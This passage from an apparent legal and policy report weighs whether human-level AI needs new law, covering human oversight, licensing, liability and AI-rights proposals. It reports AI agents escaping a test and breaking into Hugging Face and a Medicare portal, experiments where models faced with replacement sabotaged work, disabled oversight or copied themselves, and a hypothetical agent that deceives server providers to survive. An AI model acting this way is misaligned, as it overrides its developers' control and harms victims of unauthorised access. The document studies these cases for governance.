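When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Like the other high-risk duties, the article does not yet apply, and for AI in regulated products it takes effect only on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The article covers a general assistant like Astra only if somebody uses it for a high-risk purpose.

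*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present, and argues that a regulator will find this ability hard to verify. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but would need an experiment to find out whether anyone would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments of this kind, which are expensive.

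Trained people with full authority to overrule an AI system can still follow it into mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this doesn't show that the AI made them less accurate overall. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says effective oversight requires suitable intentions as well as the power to influence the system, and warns that automation bias may interfere with those intentions. The AI Act's remedy is to help supervisors "remain aware" of the bias. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, the Act names no other psychological bias, although supervisors probably have several.

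### When the system is faster or better

If a supervisor is merely slower than the system, the problem can be managed with measures that cost money but require no new legal category. Suppose a system settles 600 insurance claims an hour and a supervisor needs two minutes to check one. She can check 30 an hour, or 5%. The insurer can hire 19 more supervisors, slow the system down, have her check a random sample, or cap the payments the system may make without approval. Recital 73, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, already calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

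A system is harder to supervise when it makes better decisions than its supervisor. Suppose the system gets 98% of yes-or-no decisions right, the supervisor gets 90% right on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 116 times, and the system will be right in 98 of those. If she overrides the system whenever they disagree, she will correct 18 errors and add 98. A sensible supervisor would learn to defer, but if she always defers, she corrects none of the system's errors.

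She can still be useful if the insurer takes a second look at every case where she and the system disagree. Carefully reviewing those 116 cases could find 18 of the system's 20 errors without anyone checking the other 884. This works only if she reaches her own view before she sees the system's answer, and if the reviewers can tell which of the two is right. The reviewers can't tell which is right when the system is better than all of them and nobody has another way to check its answer.

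A system that only matched skilled people would not cause that failure, because the best of those people could still review its work. But human-level AI will probably have uneven abilities and outperform every available supervisor at some tasks. Narrow systems have done so for years. No grandmaster can reliably correct the best chess programs move by move, although anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

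### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that computers can check. There was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). One person reading 1,000 lines of the code every day would need about 46 years to finish. The next day, Lean's developers and users published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), which certified the proof as correct.

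They could do this because a Lean proof divides an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules. Checking requires no mathematical insight, and a longer proof just takes longer to check. People still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement, which is short and is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement.

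The checker could also be faulty. In September the security firm Trail of Bits had published details of a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that Lean's developers have since fixed it. The communities therefore ran several checkers on the Riemann proof, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

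The case shows that people can supervise work they could neither produce nor read, and that they don't need to understand it to do so. Rubinstein's guide to the argument is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in 76 days at the same pace of about 1,000 lines a day.

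### What a checker can settle

This kind of supervision works if people can state exactly what counts as a correct result, and if testing a result is much easier than producing it. Some software meets both conditions. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, for any file up to about a gigabyte.

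That theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a useless program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy an equivalent theorem. Somebody has to choose the right theorem to prove, which is much harder for a hospital's records system because nobody has a complete list of what such a system should and should not do.

| Work | What can settle whether the result is right | What people still have to judge |
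|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Software with an exact specification | A proof checker | Whether the specification omits something important |
| Predictions, such as who will repay a loan | The outcome, months or years later | Whether future cases will resemble past ones |
| Hiring, sentencing or political strategy | No agreed test | Almost everything |

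Most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act fall in the last two rows, so proof checkers will help least where Article 14 applies. A program could verify that a hiring system ignored applicants' sex, but it could not prove that an applicant deserved the job.

When a checker can verify a system's work, a generous interpretation of Article 14 is enough, in which a person supervises by choosing the test and reading its result. When nobody can check the work and the system does it better than any supervisor, effective oversight may be impossible. If a provider can't make a high-risk system open to effective oversight, the Act bars it from putting the system on the market for that use. If authorities enforced this rule, the category would still work, but they would be banning systems that make better decisions than people do. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives them an easy way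 to avoid such bans.

### When there is no second attempt

Product law allows for mistakes. After a product hurts someone, investigators find the cause, and officials order a recall or change the rules. AI law follows the same pattern. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

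Society can learn in this way only if it survives the first accident well enough to correct the cause. The consequences in premise 2 might make that impossible, so the rules for preventing them have to work the first time. Officials can't recall an engineered pathogen once it is spreading, and people who have lost control of the systems that run their economy may no longer be able to enforce a new rule.

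A good safety record provides little reassurance. Suppose developers have released 100 advanced models without a catastrophe. If each release had a 3% chance of causing one, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no catastrophes in 100 releases, so we couldn't confidently rule out a risk that high. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 releases would be about 95%.

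The argument is much weaker if smaller accidents of the same kind come first. The Hugging Face break-in was a recoverable accident, and it gave regulators evidence about how a group of models behaves when it gets out of control. But such warnings help only if the next failure resembles the last and there is time to act before it happens. Faster AI research shortens that time. A model that hid its aims until it was capable enough to act on them might give no warning. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports give officials information about failures but not about the ordinary operations that led up to them.

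### Approval before use

Other industries faced the possibility of irreversible harm long before AI did, and their regulators act before an accident happens. A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, and a company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor. Official control of medicines begins well before sale. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must submit detailed plans and results to the US regulator before and during trials, and that American nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

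Legislators could treat advanced AI in the same way, using a familiar category of regulation rather than a new one. A developer might need one approval before giving a model access to the company's research code, another before offering it to a few customers and a third before general release, much as a drug is tested on progressively larger groups of people. This would also cover internal use, because the first approval would come before the model did any work. The Commission already has some of the necessary powers, including access to models and blocking a release in an emergency. In the United States, Congress would probably have to act, since the June order disclaims any such authority.

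The category would fit imperfectly. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so an AI licence would have to concern particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways a model might fail. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Developers may change a model they use internally every day, whereas a certified aircraft keeps its design.

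Approval systems also owe much to past accidents. The US Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Engineers learned to test pressurised cabins more thoroughly for metal fatigue after two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954. If AI regulators had to learn in the same way, an approval system would still face the problem of irreversible harm. Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent, since Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before the country had any commercial nuclear power stations. But physicists then understood reactors much better than anyone now understands large AI models.

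If irreversible harm is a serious possibility, premise 3 is therefore partly right about the AI Act. Releasing a model first and correcting it later cannot work for such harm, so legislators would have to replace that approach for some models. But premise 3 is wrong about law in general, because other industries already use the replacement, which is licensing. Legislators also wouldn't have to wait until AI reaches human level to pass a licensing law.

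The difficult part would be deciding what evidence is enough for approval. Anthropic's case for safety still rests partly on its models' limited abilities, an argument that will not work for much more capable models. Until developers can offer stronger evidence, an honest licensing authority would have to refuse such models, and legislators should decide beforehand whether they will accept those refusals.

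## Who answers for what a human-level system does

A licence can keep a dangerous model from running, but once a model has done harm, somebody has to pay for the damage. Existing law never holds the model itself liable. It treats an AI system as property, and lawyers trace what the system does to the person or company that made, owned or used it. Premise 3 would be much better supported if human-level AI acted so independently that lawyers could no longer trace its actions to any of them.

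### How lawyers trace harm to a person

Suppose a haulage company tells an AI agent to cut its spending on spare parts, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find the lowest price the supplier has ever accepted. The supplier could sue the haulage company or the agent's developer for negligence. It would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. It wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw the exact break-in. A developer that knows its agents sometimes ignore limits can't defend itself by saying it couldn't predict which limit they would ignore next.

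Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates stays liable for defects that appear later. If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

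The supplier would get nothing from this directive, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property and data they use purely for work don't count. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has abolished that defence. AI developers will probably raise this defence, but it fails if researchers had already described the fault.

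Agency law excludes AI agents. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of their users. This makes little difference to a company's liability for the promises and advice its programs give. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay.

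The exclusion matters more for wrongs such as break-ins. If a human buyer had hacked the supplier as part of his job, the haulage company might have to pay even if it had supervised him well, because employers answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A program cannot commit a wrong in law, so the company answers only for its own carelessness. Replacing the buyer with an AI agent therefore has the perverse effect of reducing the company's liability. Legislators could correct this with one sentence making companies answer for AI agents as they do for employees.

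Rules that depend on what somebody knew or intended are harder to adapt. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading firm had known of a mistake when its software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The software followed fixed rules, so the majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote and ran it. Nobody writes the rules that a large AI model follows, so the same question about such a model might have no answer.

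Independent action alone has never stopped the law from tracing responsibility for harm to a person. A tiger acts on its own and no one can reason with it, but under common law its keeper must pay damages for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was.

### Why two law scholars would give AI rights

Making a tiger's keeper pay for the harm the tiger does won't deter the tiger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that this is the real problem with making humans answer for AI. They say frameworks that hold humans accountable will fail once AI can operate without human oversight. Worse, in their view, the law's treatment of AI as property gives humans and AI a reason to destroy each other.

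The AI they have in mind has goals that conflict to some extent with human goals. They expect this by default because nobody knows how to reliably give a model the goals its developer intended. The AI can also predict what others will do and plan around them. Its power is "moderate", roughly human level with wide margins on both sides, so it has some chance of escaping control but can't be sure of winning a fight.

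A human-level AI belongs to its developer, who may delete or retrain it at will. The developer has good reason to do so, since a model whose goals overlap with the developer's by 80% is worth much more than one with 40% overlap. If the AI resists, the police and the courts will side with the owner. An AI that can predict this has a reason to disable everyone who might help its owner, and people who can predict that have a reason to attack first.

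Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims. The payoffs are illustrative, and the AI's is listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

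Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted would help only with some payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, the right could satisfy both by giving an obedient AI 1,500 and the humans who exploit it 3,500. If the attack is worth only 3,999, there isn't enough to share. The AI would also know that humans might repeal the right once it became burdensome.

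Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights that could make both humans and AIs richer. An AI with the right to make contracts could sell a vaccine design for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't pay. Courts can enforce a series of small bargains like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to wipe out humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise humans could back any offer with a threat to damage it. They would withhold rights to privacy, self-copying and self-improvement, which they think would make people less safe.

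In their model, each trade gives each side 3 points, and trading can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, slightly more than it would get from a successful surprise attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Granting AIs these rights makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, as do humans who expect one. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think granting the rights would help by showing the AI that humans intend to trade.

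### What the game leaves out

The trades have to continue for a long time, and Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides will wait. In a footnote, they write that players who valued future trades less than present ones would generally just need more trades. That is wrong for an impatient player. Suppose the relationship has a one in 1,000 chance of ending after each trade. The expected total from trading is then 3,000 points, however many trades are possible, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000. With these payoffs, trading is better only if the chance of an ending is below six in 10,000. Larger trades would raise that limit, but developers replace their AI models often, so a model would need firm protection against retirement before trading became its better option.

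If a model could sue over its deletion, a developer who strongly suspected a problem but had little evidence might hesitate to delete it. This is a drawback because deletion is one of the few remedies that work even when nobody understands what is wrong with a model.

The assumption about goals is also less secure than it appears in the game. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 were told that models with different goals would replace them. The models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Researchers designed these situations to test whether such behaviour could occur, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would.

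Hugging Face concluded that the agents that attacked it in July 2026 were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation in August found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They don't appear to have been fighting for survival, and a bank account would not have helped with either aim. A better-sealed test environment would have done far more to prevent the attack than a right to make contracts.

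Bargaining also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the reason people might keep some work even when AI does it better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her tax return, even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was short of chips might pay people to look after its servers. But they concede that if it was short of electricity, humans would be competing with it for energy, and its best option would be to seize the power supply. Nobody can know in advance which shortage a future AI would face.

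In an earlier summary in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) write that the incentives fail only if humans lose their comparative advantage. But mutual fear or a short time horizon could make the incentives fail sooner.

Trade might also make the AI rich enough to stop needing anyone. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the AI's rights. For example, they would ban it from buying weapons and from improving itself without human oversight, and require it to keep records of how it used its computing power. An AI with property would at least have something to lose if it broke these rules. But the reason for bargaining was that people lacked control over the AI, and officials who could inspect those records and enforce those bans would already have much of that control.

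### The corporation as a precedent

Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives contract, property and tort rights to corporations, which aren't human and don't share everyone's goals. Corporations can own property without having feelings or consciousness, which answers the common objection that AI systems would need these to hold rights. Legislators can also choose which rights to grant, as they do when they let foreign companies sue but not vote.

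The corporate precedent is weaker on deterrence. The law controls a corporation through the people in it. A fine takes money from shareholders, who can replace the managers, and a judge can disqualify or imprison directors. An AI with legal personhood might have no people in it, and a fine would deter it only if its goals required money.

Identifying an AI as a legal party is also difficult. A company has a registered name and one set of accounts, while a model might run as 20,000 copies. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, a court has to decide whether they are the same party and whose money to take. Salib and Goldstein treat all the copies as one player, which is reasonable if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, but a court could not assume that. A public register of AI persons and their assets might solve the problem if every copy stayed on it.

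Limited liability has always been a drawback of corporate personhood for victims. If an AI with legal personhood had $10,000, caused $5 million of damage, and were solely responsible, its victims would share $10,000 and its developer would keep the profits. Legislators could make the developer liable too, or require insurance, but victims would then be relying on the humans behind the AI, as they do now.

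### Duties without rights, and no personhood at all

In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. They worry partly about the "AI henchman", an agent that carries out crimes a human subordinate might refuse to commit or report to the police.

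Older areas of law also deal with things directly without giving them rights. In maritime law, a creditor can ask a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a debt, even if the shipowner is abroad.

A duty of this kind would simplify the haulage case. The supplier could argue that the break-in would have been illegal for a person, that the agent should not have done it, and that whoever built or ran the agent has to answer for the failure. Legislators would still have to write that last step into law. The proposal also depends on developers being able to make agents obey the law, which is part of the unsolved problem that led Salib and Goldstein to propose rights. They say their own idea goes further, because it would let courts take money or freedoms from an AI that training had not made law-abiding.

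Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects. These laws block Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They also weaken any developer's claim that its system is a separate entity responsible for itself. But they don't settle whether the developer, the company that adapted the model or the user should pay, which is what most lawsuits will be about.

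They may also be easier to get round than they look. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American company law already allows people to set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw, leaving a legal person with no human members. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would partly prevent this by barring AI from serving as a company's director or officer.

### California's case against OpenAI

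On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the protections it builds into released products. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had got out, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

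Bonta also alleges that the models do not behave predictably. This is consistent with his claim that the attack was foreseeable. A company that knows its models behave erratically and are good at hacking can foresee that they will break in somewhere, even if it can't foresee who the victim will be.

Bonta is relying on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. California's public nuisance provisions, which date from 1872, cover interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua reports that he wants restitution, the surrender of profits, a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and orders to end the practices and the nuisance.

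The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the total would be only $3.5 million, but it could be far larger if the court counted each customer whom OpenAI had misled. The court's orders may matter more than the penalty, since they could dictate how OpenAI tests its models.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's allegations remain unproven. The court will also have to decide whether the risk of further break-ins counts as a public nuisance, and courts disagree about how broadly that category applies. A California appeals court applied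 it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker.

Florida's earlier suit is about a released product. Its claims include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Office of the Attorney General of Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by November.

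In some ways Florida has the harder case. Some of the harm it complains of happened when a user talked to ChatGPT and then hurt himself or someone else, so OpenAI can argue that the user's decision was the cause. No customer's decision came between OpenAI and the harm to Hugging Face, because the agents acted independently. That made the harm easier to trace to the company.

### Federal demands and the Medicare portal

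The US Federal Trade Commission is also using a law that doesn't mention AI, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, so whether either company broke the law is still open. The ban is better suited to helping a subscriber who believed a false promise about safety than a company hacked by somebody else's agents.

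In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The Australian government heard of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

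It is undecided whether anyone broke existing Australian law, and the question could be hard to settle under the Criminal Code. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors can attribute a fault such as intention to a company if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But an employee, agent or officer of the company must first have committed the act, and on the ordinary view software is none of these. The offence would easily cover a human contractor who did the same thing on OpenAI's behalf.

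Evidence may be harder to get than a suitable law. Bonta complains that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times but gave his office little detail, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Victims can't sue anyone if they don't know that an agent has been in their systems, or whose agent it was.

### Ability, independence and the number of parties

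Human-level ability plays almost no part in these disputes. Bonta has to prove what OpenAI knew, promised and did, and his case would be much the same if a narrow hacking program had escaped from a test.

AI systems that act independently create gaps in the law, but only in rules that require a human wrongdoer or a human state of mind, such as Australia's hacking offence and an employer's liability for its staff. Legislators could close most of these gaps by treating an AI agent's acts as those of the company that runs it, which would be a modest patch in this report's terms.

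The more ordinary problem is that several parties are involved, as was already the case with general-purpose models. In the haulage case, the developer will blame the instructions, the haulage company will blame the model, and a firm that adapted the model for the transport trade will blame both. Courts have long handled such disputes by making each liable party answerable for the whole loss and letting them divide it among themselves afterwards. The EU directive does the same for manufacturers. This approach doesn't settle which of them was at fault, but the victim no longer has to wait until that is decided.

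Tracing an AI system's actions to a responsible person or company would fail if none existed. Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers, pays the rent by doing freelance work under false names, and keeps running after the company that built it has closed. Human-level ability would matter because the agent would need to earn money, keep accounts and deceive server providers and customers for years, though a less versatile agent that was good at theft might also support itself.

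AI developers could finance a fund to compensate the victims of such an agent, as insurers in many countries do for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. But no fund could cover an irreversible catastrophe, and none would deter the agent. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most persuasive here, because there is no owner to sue and the agent might have property to lose. But an agent that already earns money under false names can keep its property without a court's help, and it would have to reveal itself to claim any rights.

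## Whether a difference in kind needs a sharp border

Whether human-level AI differs in kind from narrow AI is a separate question from whether anyone can say where one ends and the other begins. An agent that rents its own servers and earns its own living is clearly a different sort of thing from a program that ranks job applications, but nobody could say which improvement to the program would turn it into the agent. Sceptics sometimes confuse these questions when they argue that human-level AI must be more of the same because nobody can find the point where narrow AI ends. Their opponents sometimes make the same mistake, arguing that the two are so obviously different that the law can simply give each its own rules.

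### The heap

The sceptics' argument has the same form as an ancient Greek puzzle. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step implies that even a million grains are not a heap, which is absurd.

Suppose engineers add one skill at a time to the hiring program. It learns to schedule interviews, then to draft contracts, then to run the payroll, and so on through 10,000 office tasks. No single addition seems to make a narrow system human-level, yet by the end the program can do most of an office's work.

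Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that one particular grain turns the pile into a heap, although nobody can know which. Others hold that truth comes in degrees, so each grain might make it one ten-thousandth truer that the pile is a heap. Each step of the argument is then almost true, but the small errors add up. A big enough pile is a heap on both accounts. Anyone who denies a difference between narrow and human-level AI only because every step between them is small would also have to deny that there are heaps, bald men and old people.

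Clear cases on either side of a border don't determine where it should go. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines 100 women arranged by height and asks where the tall ones begin. The shortest and tallest women are easy to classify, but some people might count the tallest 10% as tall and others the tallest 40%. Neither group is wrong until somebody explains what the line is for, since reaching a shelf and playing professional basketball take different heights. Likewise, a line meant to keep hackers away from powerful models would fall in a different place from one meant to trigger help for people who lose their jobs.

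A legislator may not need a difference in kind. American courts have said that murder and manslaughter, when both result from recklessness, differ in degree and not in kind, yet the two crimes have different names and very different sentences. A difference in kind would, however, be a reason to think that adjusting the existing rules won't be enough, which is premise 3.

### When a technology deserves its own law

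In the 1990s, lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, compared a law of cyberspace to a course on the law of the horse. Many court cases involve horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses. But a kick is best understood alongside other injuries, and a sale alongside other sales, so a course that collected the horse cases would miss the principles behind them.

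Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, therefore advised lawyers to get intellectual property law right in general and then apply it to computer networks. He admitted that he knew little about networks and expected that knowledge to be out of date within five years. Lawyers hadn't even worked out how copyright applied to photocopiers. Networks made copying cheaper, but so had the printing press, and he thought that "movement along a cost continuum" gave no reason to change the substance of the law. He supported some changes, such as property rights in internet domain names, because they would bring the internet under ordinary property law.

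Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that the internet reveals something about law in general. Four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and the physical world, or "architecture". Online, software takes the place of architecture. For example, laws against selling pornography to children work in shops partly because a child can't easily pass for an adult. When Lessig wrote, website operators couldn't tell children from adults, so the same law achieved much less. Legislators could change the law or use it to change the software, perhaps by encouraging browsers that signal when the user is a child.

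Easterbrook and Lessig were arguing about what law schools should teach, but each argument can serve as a test for legislation. Easterbrook would ask whether general rules already cover the problem. Lessig would ask whether the technology removes something those rules relied on without saying so. Lessig did not think every specialised subject would pass his test, and in the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse* he says he is not defending the law of the horse itself.

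Easterbrook's test counts against a separate law for human-level AI. California is suing OpenAI under general laws, one of them from 1872, and most of the remaining gaps in liability need only modest amendments. Easterbrook could also describe cheap copies of a skilled worker as another shift along a continuum of cost.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because some rules work only while something remains expensive. Lessig's example is junk email. Advertisers could buy ten million addresses for $100, and methods that had been tolerable when each message needed a stamp became a nuisance. He suggested a law requiring labels on such messages, and in 2003 Congress passed an act specifically about commercial email without having to decide where cyberspace began.

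Human-level AI would pass Lessig's test in several ways. The law relies on office work being done by people who can refuse an order or testify about it, and on few people being able to break into a well-defended network. But present systems are already removing the second protection, so AI doesn't need human-level ability to pass the test.

Lessig's remedy doesn't require a sharp border either. Legislators could make every AI agent, clever or stupid, carry an identifier that names whoever runs it, so that the victim of a break-in could find out whom to sue. Lessig would want the identifier to reveal no more than necessary and the requirement to be public, since people rarely notice rules that are built into software. He thought users probably took AOL's limit of 23 people per chat room for a technical necessity. A government could similarly have AI advisers steer people away from a subject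 without anyone learning whose decision it was.

### Where three properties meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the important difference is the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), which is how he describes AGI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that this combination makes people so effective and so unlike existing software, and that a machine with all three properties could replace people wholesale.

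In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he arranges systems on a ladder rather than claiming that there is a single human level. He admits the ladder's labels are reductive but keeps them because they correspond to important thresholds in AI's effects on society. "Full" AGI, a high rung, performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no person can do. A system that matches average people is two rungs lower, so his warnings about full AGI do not automatically apply to it.

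Removing one property at a time tests the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An agent that could break into networks for weeks without help, but do nothing else, would lack generality and could still shut down hospitals. An adviser that had expert knowledge of every field but only answered questions would lack autonomy, but it could help a murderer design a pathogen. Somebody could also supply much of the missing autonomy with a short program that carried out the adviser's suggestions and asked what to do next. An assistant with autonomy and generality but little intelligence would bungle its tasks and lose its owner's money.

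Two of the three properties can therefore be enough for a catastrophe. Aguirre partly allows for this. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties, but adds that these tools must be controllable to a degree that matches their capability. The hacking agent would fail that condition. But then a tool's safety depends on how controllable it is, and lacking one of the properties only helps by making control easier.

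The combination does matter for replacing workers, because only a system with all three properties could do all the work of an office. The hacking agent can't run a payroll, and the adviser needs someone to ask the next question and act on the answer. This fits the earlier finding that, of the dangers examined, only the replacement of labour depends on matching human ability across a broad range of tasks.

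The change still need not be sudden, because each property comes in degrees. For example, an agent may be able to work alone for a minute, a day or a month. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of a job a system can take over is the product of its scores for the three properties, each between 0 and 1. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 can take over about 8% of the job. Raising the lowest score to 0.9 increases this to about 73%. That is a large increase, but the share rises steadily as the score does.

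Fire also needs three things that come in degrees: fuel, oxygen and heat. But paper either catches fire or doesn't, because burning produces the heat that keeps it burning. If AI has a natural border of this sort, it is most likely in AI research, where each advance could start to help produce the next. A system could cross that border without being good at most other human work.

### A wicked problem

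Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, looks for a difference in kind in the problem of governing AGI. She uses the distinction between tame and wicked problems that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973. A tame problem is well defined, and people can tell when they have solved it. With a wicked problem, people disagree about what the problem is, no solution is final, and answers are only better or worse. Each attempt has consequences that nobody can undo. Rittel and Webber listed ten characteristics of wicked problems, and Doker applies all ten to AGI.

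She argues that regulators are wrong to assume fixed rules can manage AGI as they manage narrow AI. She thinks AGI needs its own governance model, which lawmakers would keep revising. She would start work on it before AGI arrives, while there is still time to gain experience.

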